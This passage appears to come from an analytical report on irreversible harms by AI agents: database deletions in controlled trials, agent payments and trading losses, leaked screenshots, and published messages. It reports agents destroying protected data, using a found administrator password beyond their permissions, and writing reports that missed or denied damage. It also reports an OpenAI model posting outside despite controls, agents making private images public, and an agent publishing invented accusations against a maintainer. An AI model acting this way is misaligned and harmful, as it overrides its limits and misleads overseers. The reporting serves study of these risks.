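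That result is less impressive than it sounds, as the paper acknowledges. Each backup was made just after the data was loaded, and nobody placed an order between the backup and the mistake, so the nine-hour gap could not arise. In a working shop, the SQLite copy would have lost all nine hours of data because SQLite has no log to replay. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, so an operator would have to remove it by hand.

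### 9,468 trials with live agents

In the second part, six small open models worked as agents on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. The tasks sounded ordinary but contained traps. In one, the agent was told that the disk was 95 per cent full and asked to free space. In another, it was asked to clean up staging, and a careless agent might delete production data.

The main comparison uses four of the models and 432 trials per system, with default settings and no backups set up in advance.

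| System | Trials that lost protected rows | Still lost after the system's own undo | Of those, trials that lost original records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 |

Permanent loss ranged from none of the 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15 per cent on MySQL and SQLite. The agents were no more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected rows slightly more often than on PostgreSQL. They mostly destroyed the rows by dropping or emptying tables, and Cassandra had taken a snapshot each time.

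The model mattered about as much as the database. In the same default settings, permanent loss ranged from 3.0 per cent for the best of the four models to 16.8 per cent for the worst. The study therefore doesn't support considering only the model or only how well the database can undo deletions.

In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss (last column), the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and the orders themselves survived. Most of these losses came from a task that told the agent to remove everything except five named tables, which did not include the backup. An operator would still want to keep that backup, but it's hard to call the deletion the agent's mistake when the agent was following instructions.

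Some of the other figures reflect choices in the test setup. MySQL normally keeps a change log, but the test setup loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial, so the log could not be used to rebuild anything. On a real server with a complete log, MySQL might do better. On Valkey, the setup put production data in the database where every connection starts. In 23 trials, an agent that meant to empty staging emptied production instead because it had not switched databases first.

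The results for ClickHouse and Cassandra come from a recovery test that the researchers added after seeing their first results. They replayed the agents' commands and tried to undo the damage within seconds. This timing favors ClickHouse, where a dropped table can be restored for only eight minutes and anyone who noticed the loss later would be too late.

The differences between systems are also less certain than they would be with 432 independent trials. Each system was tested on only 36 distinct versions of the tasks, and repeating a version with the same model usually gave the same outcome. Allowing for this, the paper estimates MySQL's rate at between 7 and 25 per cent.

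Restricting the agents' permissions helped on some systems. On Valkey and Kafka, withholding the commands that empty or delete a whole store ended the loss of original records. On PostgreSQL it made no difference, because agents could still delete rows. There were 21 such losses before the restriction and 21 after. In the disk-space task, when PostgreSQL or MySQL blocked the agent from dropping or emptying a table, the agent sometimes deleted rows instead.

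Restoring data requires knowing what is missing, and the agents did not reliably report this either. After correcting errors in their automatic scoring, Kaya and colleagues found no usable account of the damage in 149 of 739 damaging trials, or 20 per cent. In 123 of those, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its turn limit. At least 26 of the 616 written reports missed or denied the change. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers did not reread the reports that had passed the automatic check. They advise operators to compare the data before and after instead of asking the agent what changed.

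The study is weak evidence about the agents that companies use. It tested only models small enough to run on a laptop, not frontier models or commercial products. On MongoDB, Kafka and Valkey, none of the four main models completed even half of the simple control tasks. Four of the seven preregistered hypotheses failed to meet the study's standard, and two of the three that passed did so largely because of how the setups were defined.

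The authors also develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and their team sells a related commercial product, so they would presumably welcome a finding that database settings matter. But they disclosed this interest in advance, published all their trial records and reported their failed hypotheses. Their best-supported result is fairly modest. Only some databases can undo a drop, and this can decide whether the same mistake is permanent.

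### When a restore erases later work

Restoring a database to an earlier state can erase work people have done since then. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly deletes last March's orders at 11:00, and nobody notices until 15:00, when the shop has taken another 160 orders. Returning the whole database to 10:59 recovers the March orders but erases the 160 new ones.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this conflict on text files by trying three ways to remove an agent's edit after a colleague had edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved original also erased the colleague's edit. A more cautious rule restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left both edits in place for a person to sort out. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's.

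The merge worked only because the edits were in separate places. When the colleague and the agent changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged, because no program could determine from the text which words the colleague wanted to keep.

In Git, the usual way to undo the latest commit (a saved version of the code) is to move the project back by one commit. This undoes the wrong commit if a colleague has committed something since the agent did. In the tests, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch but left their file on disk. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

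The SQLite test is the most worrying because the loss would be easy to miss. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so an automatic before-and-after comparison would have reported a perfect restore.

A narrower undo avoided this kind of loss. When the agent had changed a value in one row, the undo reversed that change only if the row had not changed again. It left later edits to other rows intact.

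These were small tests with invented data, and Waghmare and Sufi chose situations where they expected problems. The colleague always finished before the restore began, so the tests don't cover someone saving a file during a restore. They show that a correct restore can destroy good work, but not how often that happens.

When Railway recovers a database from a change log, it builds the restored copy next to the original, which keeps running, and the customer copies the missing rows across. This overwrites nothing, so the shop would recover its March data and keep its 160 new orders. Someone still has to find the right rows and decide what to do about any that changed in the meantime, so this takes longer than pressing a restore button.

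### Is a copy beyond the agent's reach enough?

Kaya and colleagues write that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data was saved by a layer the agent could not reach. That fits DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, where the provider held the surviving copy. The Replit case is less clear, because its checkpoints survived but no public source establishes that the agent was unable to delete them.

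Copies that an agent could delete can also survive because the agent has no reason to touch them. On ClickHouse, an agent could have eliminated the eight-minute recovery window by adding one word to its command. Cassandra's snapshots were safer in these trials because the agents could send commands only to the database. A coding agent that can run any command on the same server might delete the snapshot files too.

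Still, a backup is unreliable if the agent can delete it. The 215 trials that lost only the backup table are the best illustration. The wording of the task may explain some of these losses, but in 61 of the trials nobody had asked the agent to remove unlisted tables. It was trying to free disk space, and deleting a duplicate of the orders looked like an easy way to do it.

A backup that the agent can't reach also has to be recent, and the customer has to be able to get it from the provider. The copy that PocketOS first fell back on was three months old. If Railway did keep disaster backups of every volume, it should have had one of the volume that antjanlaban deleted, but the employee who replied did not offer it. PocketOS got its data back after its founder's post spread widely online, though it isn't known whether the publicity made a difference.

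An agent's access may also change during a task. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a table and gave the agents restricted accounts. The agents came across the password in 106 of 4,032 such trials and used it in 24. They mostly used it to finish requested changes that their own accounts could not make. In two trials, the agent used it to destroy protected data permanently, once by dropping an entire MongoDB database. Once an agent had read the password, it could also have deleted any backup that the administrator's account had permission to delete.

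Ordinary hosting tools can also leave backups open to deletion or damage. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists calls for deleting both volumes and their backups. A database restored from a change log holds a credential that can also write to the original database's archive, so anyone who can read the restored database's settings could damage that archive.

Railway recommends a daily export for "an offsite copy that survives anything happening to the project". But customers who follow its instructions create the export's storage inside the same project and give the storage key to a service there. An agent that controls the project might therefore be able to delete both the database and the export. Sending the export to another company's storage, with a key that can add files but not remove them, would protect the customer better.

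## Payments and trades

Restoring a backup doesn't reverse a payment. Once an agent has paid someone, getting the money back depends on the payment system's rules and often on the recipient's consent. A mistaken purchase may therefore cost only return postage if the agent paid by credit card, but the full price if it paid on a blockchain.

### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes once the price falls below $100, then goes to bed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of several new standards for such purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the agent to have mandates, which are signed digital records of what it may buy and how it may pay.

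Because the user will be asleep when the agent checks out, the agent first drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain limits, such as the $100 ceiling, and the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent. The user approves them on a screen run by ordinary software, not a language model. AP2 recommends that the mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

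When the price drops, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the item and the price. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact checkout and sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details. If the purchase fits the user's limits, the company releases a payment credential. On a card network, the credential is usually a token that stands in for the card number. Mastercard says its Agentic Tokens protect card data and allow controls on each transaction.

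The shop checks the purchase mandate and asks its payment processor to charge the card. The bank that issued the card then approves or refuses the charge. This step, called authorisation, reserves the money, and the banks transfer it later, at settlement. The shop can cancel the charge before submitting it for settlement, but after that it has to send a refund. If the user disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what the user allowed, what the shop offered and what the agent signed.

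These checks would stop the agent from paying $140, which breaks a written limit, but not from buying the wrong colour if the mandate doesn't mention colour. In the earlier version 0.1 of AP2, the user signs a description of the request as the agent has understood it, so someone who skims it may sign a misunderstanding. A shop that finds the request unclear can make the user come back and choose, but it doesn't have to, and it may lose the sale by doing so.

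To prevent double payments after a dropped connection, version 0.2 also bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A faulty agent could still break this rule, so it's safer if the companies that verify the mandates also watch for repeats.

### What each payment system can undo

The simplest way to reverse a card payment is a refund from the shop. If the shop refuses, the cardholder's bank may be able to take the money back through the card network, which is called a chargeback. The bank needs a recognised reason, such as fraud, a missing delivery or goods that don't match their description, and the shop can contest the claim. Visa's and Mastercard's rules generally allow 120 days for a chargeback, though the starting date and some limits vary with the reason.

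A buyer who simply regrets an order has to rely on the shop's returns policy or on consumer law. In the European Union, for example, buyers can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery, though they may have to pay the return postage. A card purchase is therefore usually compensable, but the buyer may not get back all the money they spent.

Instant bank transfers offer much less recourse. On FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, a completed transfer is final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank can decline. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation requires banks to deliver euro transfers within ten seconds. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check before a transfer whether the recipient's name matches the account. This check may catch a mistyped account number, but it won't stop an agent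 from paying the intended supplier for the wrong goods.

Britain requires banks to reimburse many people who were tricked into sending a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, whether or not the banks recover the money. The scheme covers deception, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent made an honest mistake.

A payment on a blockchain is usually final within seconds or minutes and doesn't go through a bank. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets software pay this way for things like data and computing time. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how it works. A server answers a request with a price and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The buyer's software signs an authorisation to transfer USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain.

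Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, note that a facilitator only passes the payment to the seller and never returns funds. If the seller delivers nothing, the buyer can only ask the seller to make a new payment back. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze tokens at an address, but this doesn't refund the buyer.

| Method | Who can return the money | Time limit | Does the recipient have to agree? |
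|---|---|---|---|
| Card refund | The shop | Set by its policy or by consumer law | Usually, unless the law requires it |
| Card chargeback | The cardholder's bank, through the network | Generally 120 days | No, but the recipient can contest it |
| Instant bank transfer | The recipient or the recipient's bank | Final within seconds | Usually, though some fraud victims get compensation from the banks |
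| USDC through x402 | The recipient, with a new payment | Final once the blockchain has confirmed it | Yes |

Mastercard naturally prefers the first two rows. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy*, its executives argued in July 2026 that agents will rely on cards because buyers need dispute rights, and that stablecoins such as USDC still lack comparable protections. That is a good argument for a $100 pair of shoes, but it hardly matters for a one-cent payment, because nobody would bother to dispute it and the card fee would exceed the price. But an agent that makes the same one-cent mistake 100,000 times has lost $1,000, and on x402 it would have to ask each seller for a refund.

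### Who pays for the agent's mistake

Most payment law assumes that a person made or authorised the payment. In the United States, Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. Use is unauthorised if it is by a person who has no authority from the cardholder and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, generally doesn't protect consumers against transfers made by someone they gave access to their account, unless they have told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

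Neither regulation directly addresses who bears the cost of an agent's mistakes. If a court treated the agent like a relative who had borrowed the card, the user would probably bear it. But both rules refer to a "person", and an agent isn't one. A court might instead treat the agent as the user's own tool, which would also tend to leave the cost with the user, or decide that the agent had no authority to exceed its instructions.

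Version 0.1 of AP2 includes the example of an agent that picks red shoes instead of blue. If the user approved the final cart, their signature is evidence against a refund. If the user never saw the cart, comparing the purchase with the mandate should show that the agent broke its instructions. These examples are only a guide, and each payment network still decides who is liable. Version 0.1 aims to place responsibility on the user, the shop or the card issuer in nearly every case, so someone who did nothing wrong may have to pay when an agent orders the wrong thing from an honest shop. Version 0.2 leaves dispute resolution to others.

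*Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Visa will apply essentially its usual tests: whether the customer really meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, described the same gap in June 2026. He conceded that things might change if both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem", and said Visa was changing its tokens and data collection to prevent this. Those changes may make such errors rarer, but they don't determine who pays for the ones that remain.

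In its summary of a report it commissioned with the data firm Artemis, Visa acknowledges that it isn't obvious whether the user, the agent's platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible for a wrong purchase. Visa adds that when agents pay other agents in a chain, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong.

Mastercard and Google have tried to improve the evidence with a framework called Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, it combines the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Such a record could show a bank that the user had allowed $100 and the agent had paid $140, but not who owes the extra $40. Until the networks write a rule for this, liability will probably depend on which existing dispute category the user's bank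 chooses.

### What agents can pay with now

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token for the user's card and notifies the merchant and the issuing bank that an agent is involved. An agent first made a purchase on Mastercard's network in the third quarter of 2025, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that US Bank and Citibank cardholders could already use the service. Shopify's checkout, Shop Pay, now uses it as well.

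In June 2026, Mastercard added Agent Pay for Machines, which handles payments as small as fractions of a cent. Companies can set spending limits that software enforces, according to The Paypers. In one of Mastercard's examples, an agent buys a domain name, hosting and other web assets for a business from a single instruction. If the agent misunderstands that instruction, the owner has several purchases to reverse, perhaps under different refund policies. Mastercard promises guaranteed settlement across cards, bank accounts and stablecoins, but this mainly protects sellers because guaranteed payment doesn't give the buyer a right to a refund.

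On 10 June, Visa (2026) announced an agreement with OpenAI to bring Visa payments into OpenAI's products. Users can set spending limits, restrict the types of merchant or require their approval for purchases. Mastercard has since reached its own agreement with OpenAI. Visa expects people to approve most purchases at first, but Ortutay and Sweet quote Forestell on what might happen after a user has done so a thousand times: "And then your agent says, 'Do you want me to just not check?'" If the user agrees, the agent stops asking for approval, and any mistakes have to be prevented by the limits or reversed under the refund rules.

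In March 2026, OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, an earlier attempt at shopping through ChatGPT, after errors and a 4 per cent fee that merchants disliked. Customers confirmed their purchases themselves, and according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), the retailers handled returns. Walmart told WIRED that the conversion rate was three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that sent shoppers to its own website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

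### How many payments agents really make

Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, spoke of "early days" in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Leans Into Agentic Commerce and Stablecoins While Card Volumes Rise*. He used the same phrase on the company's third-quarter call in the autumn. By then agents' transactions were increasing every week but were still not significant overall, The Paypers reported. Mastercard has an incentive to report large numbers, so the admission is quite convincing. On 18 November, Visa extended its Agentic Ready programme to merchants and payment processors, with more than 140 participants, though much of what it described was still testing.

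Neither network publishes a count that outsiders can check. The x402 protocol is easier to study because its payments appear on public blockchains, and several groups have counted them. Their main difficulty is that a blockchain shows which address paid, but not whether an agent, a simple script or the seller controlled it.

Ling and colleagues traced payments on Base, the blockchain that carries much of x402's traffic, from September 2025 to June 2026. They looked for money that went back to the payer or stayed within a group of linked addresses. In *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), Noah Hodge of the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs covered three blockchains from May 2025. He first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. He then applied a loose and a strict test for whether the remaining buyers behaved like agents.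 Visa and Artemis removed payments they identified as tests or wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to fake demand.

| Count | All payments | What remained after checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | $44.1 million in 136.7 million payments | Between $187,861 and $20.3 million |
| Hodge | $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments | $25.6 million, of which 0.6 to 7.5 per cent looked like agents |
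| Visa and Artemis, to 21 April 2026 | Higher than the adjusted total | $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments |

The lower figure in the first row, $187,861, counts only payments to services that Ling and colleagues could identify in x402's main catalogue. The upper figure includes every payment that they couldn't show to be circular, even if they didn't know who received it. They classed 21 per cent of all payments as fictitious and another 64 per cent as internal to a linked group. Some of these internal payments may be legitimate bookkeeping by companies that hold many customers' wallets, but they don't show outside demand.

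Hodge's percentages come to between about $154,000 and $1.9 million since May 2025. He estimates that agents currently spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is less than a single busy shop takes in. He acknowledges that his tests miss agents that buy the same service repeatedly, because they count a buyer as an agent only if its payments vary in size. Even if he has missed nine agents out of ten, the true total would still be small.

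Other counts differ mostly because of their dates and the addresses they include. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found only $639,049 in 11.64 million payments on Base. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a later adjusted total of $19 million from Visa and Artemis, and says about 4,000 wallets made roughly 90 per cent of the spending. Monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

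The number of payments is an especially poor guide. Because facilitators pay the blockchain fees, someone can send the same few dollars back and forth millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totalled about $355,583. The catalogue is also inflated. It listed 25,163 services on Base, but these led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

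### The $250,000 tip

On 20 February 2026, Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He asked it to turn the money into $1 million and gave it its own account on X. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and the wallet came to hold 5 per cent of the supply.

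Soon afterwards, a user asked the agent for 4 SOL, roughly $300, claiming that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus caught from a lobster. The agent sent him every LOBSTAR token it had, about 52.4 million. Another user suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many because it misread an unformatted number that a service returned.

The amounts support this explanation. ForkLog valued the transfer at about $250,000, and a thousandth of that is $250, close to the value of the 4 SOL the user requested. The agent posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", which fits neither the request nor a thousandfold error. As with the deleted databases, the agent's later description is less useful than the record of what it did. Still, the unit error is one user's explanation, and only the agent's logs could confirm it.

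Reports of the loss range from $250,000 to about $442,000. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* gives $441,000 in an AI-generated summary. The higher figures probably reflect a later price, since ForkLog put the same tokens at $440,000 after the story had spread. All of these figures are paper values for tokens that Pash hadn't bought. The recipient got only about $40,000 because so few people were buying that his own sale pushed the price down. The agent would have had the same problem selling everything at once, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the loss.

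Nobody could cancel the transfer. The recipient could have returned the tokens at first, but after selling them he would have had to buy them back at a rising price. A wallet that refused any transfer above, say, $500 would have prevented the loss even if the agent never noticed its mistake.

The transfer may also have been staged. ForkLog reports that some people were sceptical at the time and quotes a user who saw the episode as an example of how people will use agents for fraud, though he didn't show that this transfer was fake. The publicity raised the price of LOBSTAR, which gave anyone who held the token a motive to stage it. But that doesn't prove anyone did, and people also make unit errors by accident.

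### Why an opposite trade doesn't restore the first

Agents can also place orders on ordinary markets. Alpaca, an American broker, publishes an MCP server whose tools let a model buy and sell shares, options and cryptocurrencies. Many other brokers and exchanges accept orders from any program with valid credentials, so an agent that can write code can often trade through them without a product built for agents.

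Suppose an agent should buy 100 shares but buys 1,000 at $50.10 each, then sells the extra 900 to correct the error. If it sells them at $49.90, the correction costs $180 plus any fees. If the price has fallen to $48, the correction costs $1,890 plus any fees. If the price has risen, the sale could make a profit. The second trade removes the unwanted shares but leaves a gain or a loss, and often a tax record. It also doesn't cancel the first trade for the seller, who may already have used the money.

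Mistaken sales can be harder to correct. If an agent sells shares that its owner has held for ten years, it can buy the same number back a minute later, but the sale may have triggered tax on ten years of gains. In a thinly traded market, buying back the asset moves the price, as the sale of the LOBSTAR tokens did.

Exchanges can cancel some trades, but only under narrow conditions. Under the "clearly erroneous" rules of US stock exchanges, a member generally has to ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. During normal hours, the price usually has to be at least 10 per cent away from a reference price for shares up to $25, 5 per cent for shares up to $50 and 3 per cent above that. Few trades now qualify, because the exchanges also block most trades outside moving price bands. The agent above paid the market price, so its trade would stand even if it had bought shares in the wrong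 company.

These rules protect the market from absurd prices but reasonably don't let traders undo bad decisions, since the seller did nothing wrong and needs to know that the sale is final. US brokers must also check orders before they reach an exchange and block those that exceed preset limits or appear to be errors. But a limit that suits the broker's own risk may be far too high for a customer with a small account, who would do better to set a lower one.

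Live trials have mostly shown how quickly agents can lose real money. In the autumn of 2025, the research company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on the exchange Hyperliquid. After about two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four had lost money, with GPT-5 down more than 60 per cent. One short run per model can't separate skill from luck, and the models were older than today's. Most of the losses also came from ordinary bad bets, which no cancellation rule would cover.

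ForkLog also repeats a story that Kevin Xu, the head of Alpha AI, gave the agent Clawdbot (later renamed OpenClaw) a portfolio to turn into $1 million. The agent reportedly produced 25 strategies and more than 3,000 reports, then lost everything. The story is an anecdote, without trading records to support it.

### Project Vend: many small losses

A spending limit would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but it does little against an agent that loses a few dollars at a time, as one did in Anthropic's Project Vend. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and played the part of the wholesaler.

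According to Anthropic, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. It offered Anthropic's employees 25 per cent off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius said it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. The steepest fall in net worth came after Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid.

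None of these sales would have looked alarming on its own, so a person asked to approve one might well have agreed. Asking about every can of drink would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. Claudius could correct a price for the next customer, but it couldn't reasonably demand more money from the last one. Checks such as a rule against selling below cost or a pause whenever the week's losses reached $50 could have caught the pattern.

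The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, supports this. Newer models had better records of what each item cost and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, but this helped less because the manager approved most requests for generous treatment.

A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* did worse, ending more than $1,000 in debt after reporters set out to manipulate it and persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. The reporters and some of the Anthropic customers were unusually determined, so neither trial shows what an ordinary shop would lose. But anyone can talk to an agent that runs a public shop, and a customer who discovers that it gives discounts on request has good reason to come back.

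## Sent messages and published information

Unlike a mistaken payment, information cannot be returned once someone has read it. Even if the sender deletes every copy within reach, others may survive in forwarded emails, backups, screenshots and search engines' caches. Sending information is therefore the clearest example of an irreversible action an agent can take. How much the sender can still repair depends on what the message said and how far it has spread.

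### From draft to consequence

Suppose a letting agency has an AI agent that answers its email. In a message to an applicant for a flat, the AI agent mistakenly attaches another tenant's payslip, says that the flat has a parking space when it doesn't, and offers a rent of £900 instead of £1,000.

Staff can fix any mistake in an agent's email by editing it while it is still a draft that only their agency can open. If the agent has scheduled the email for 9:00, they can cancel it until then. Gmail's "Undo Send" also works by delaying the email, but only for up to 30 seconds. That helps a person who notices a mistake just after pressing send, but not an operator who reads the agent's sent folder the next morning.

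Whether the agency can recall the email after sending it depends on the recipient's mail system. Microsoft's Outlook can generally recall messages only within one organisation, so the agency might be able to recall an email to a colleague but not this one. The applicant's phone may also have shown the first lines in a notification before she opened anything. Once the email can't be recalled, the three mistakes have different remedies.

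| Stage | Payslip (disclosure) | Parking space (false statement) | £900 rent (commitment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft or scheduled | Remove it | Edit it | Edit it |
| Sent but unread | Ask her to delete it unopened | Send a correction, which she may see first | Withdraw the offer |
| Read | Ask her to delete it, though she now knows the salary | Send a correction, which repairs most of the damage | In English law, usually still possible to withdraw until she accepts |
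| Acted on | If she has passed it on, there are more people to ask | If she has turned down another flat, a correction comes too late | If she has accepted, the agency may have to honour it |

A public post is harder to follow through these stages because one person may be repeating it while another hasn't seen it yet. Deleting the original doesn't remove other people's copies. On the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, another user's copy of a public repository (a project's store of files) stays up after the owner deletes the original.

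### Private images in public repositories

In September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had made more than 13,000 internal images public, a pattern it named PixelLeak. The images came from 343 organisations and were spread over more than 900 GitHub repositories, according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*.

The leaks began when developers asked agents to fix something visible, such as the layout of a page, and to show reviewers how it looked before and after. Reviewers discuss such a fix in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A person can add pictures to a pull request through a web browser, but agents usually work through GitHub's command-line tool, which couldn't attach images at the time. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) explains that some agents first tried a private repository.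 When the upload failed or the reviewers couldn't see the pictures, the agents created a public repository.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code on a copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent wrote that reviewers had to see the images and that the project's own repository could hold only one file, so it created a new public repository. In the explanation TechRadar quotes, the agent doesn't consider who else could see the images. Creating a repository, uploading a picture and posting a link are routine steps. A person asked to approve the new repository might see only a name like "pr-assets", and not the customer records about to go into it.

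Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent running on an employee's laptop posted a utility company's bills through the employee's personal GitHub account. The security team wasn't monitoring that account, so the bills were still online when Glow got in touch. A financial firm exposed a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the upload method as a reusable skill within a week, then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features months from release.

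In about a third of the organisations, the workaround came from gitshot, an existing open-source tool that developers were running to publish screenshots for reviewers. At several large ones, though, the agent had found the tool on its own.

How much harm followed is unknown. Mynavi News notes that Glow has not said whether outsiders took the images, or how it found and counted them. As a security company, Glow also benefits from an alarming number. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) counts harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence. It therefore excludes a demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The billing records were certainly exposed, but by that test the harm remains unproven. The companies may never find out whether anyone took the images, since people can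 download a public image without identifying themselves, so it is safer to assume that someone did.

Deleting the images is still worthwhile, because it ends the exposure if nobody has found them. Finding them can take some searching, and Glow recommends checking the personal accounts of current and former staff, including parts of GitHub that don't appear in the normal file list. Some disclosures also become harmless with time or effort. A company can replace a leaked password, and a screenshot of a new feature stops being secret when the feature launches, but neither remedy works for a customer's bills.

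GitHub added image attachments to its command-line tool on 1 September, eight days before Glow began notifying companies. This removes the main reason for the workaround, except at organisations that run GitHub's software on their own servers, where the new option isn't supported.

Nobody had attacked these agents, and that seems to be typical. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. In those 62, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard.

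In *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub*, CybelAngel, another security vendor, describes what may be a more complete leak, in which a whole folder of private notes on clients' strategy appeared in a public repository. CybelAngel blames an agent because the folder contained a Claude Code configuration file that described the notes as not being in Git at all. But the file shows only that someone had used Claude Code on the folder, and a person could have published it afterwards. Reports of this kind often need checking. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, and found that two, including the one about the deleted Swedish television season, were contradicted by their own sources.

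### Research results on the wrong site

OpenAI asked an internal model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask for a pull request on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model followed the contest's instructions and opened a pull request, despite controls meant to keep it from posting outside.

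OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several contestants had already read it and used the method. Six successive record entries cite the pull request. One came from a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude read the pull request and built on the idea.

The disclosure was irreversible because OpenAI can't make the method secret again. It's harder to say who was harmed, since the contestants got a better method and OpenAI got the credit. If the pull request had contained a customer's medical file instead of a training method, closing it just as quickly would not have undone the disclosure either, and the harm would have been far greater. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other incidents, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring.

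### An attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing tool for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

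As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words in which it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised in the discussion and in a new post, but the attack stayed online, and a reader who followed a direct link to it could easily miss the apology.

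The agent ran on OpenClaw, and its operator eventually came forward anonymously. The operator claimed not to have asked for an attack or read the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator could have used those reports to approve or reject the agent's replies, but had waived approval in advance. After the backlash, the operator told the agent to be more professional, and left it running for six days after the attack.

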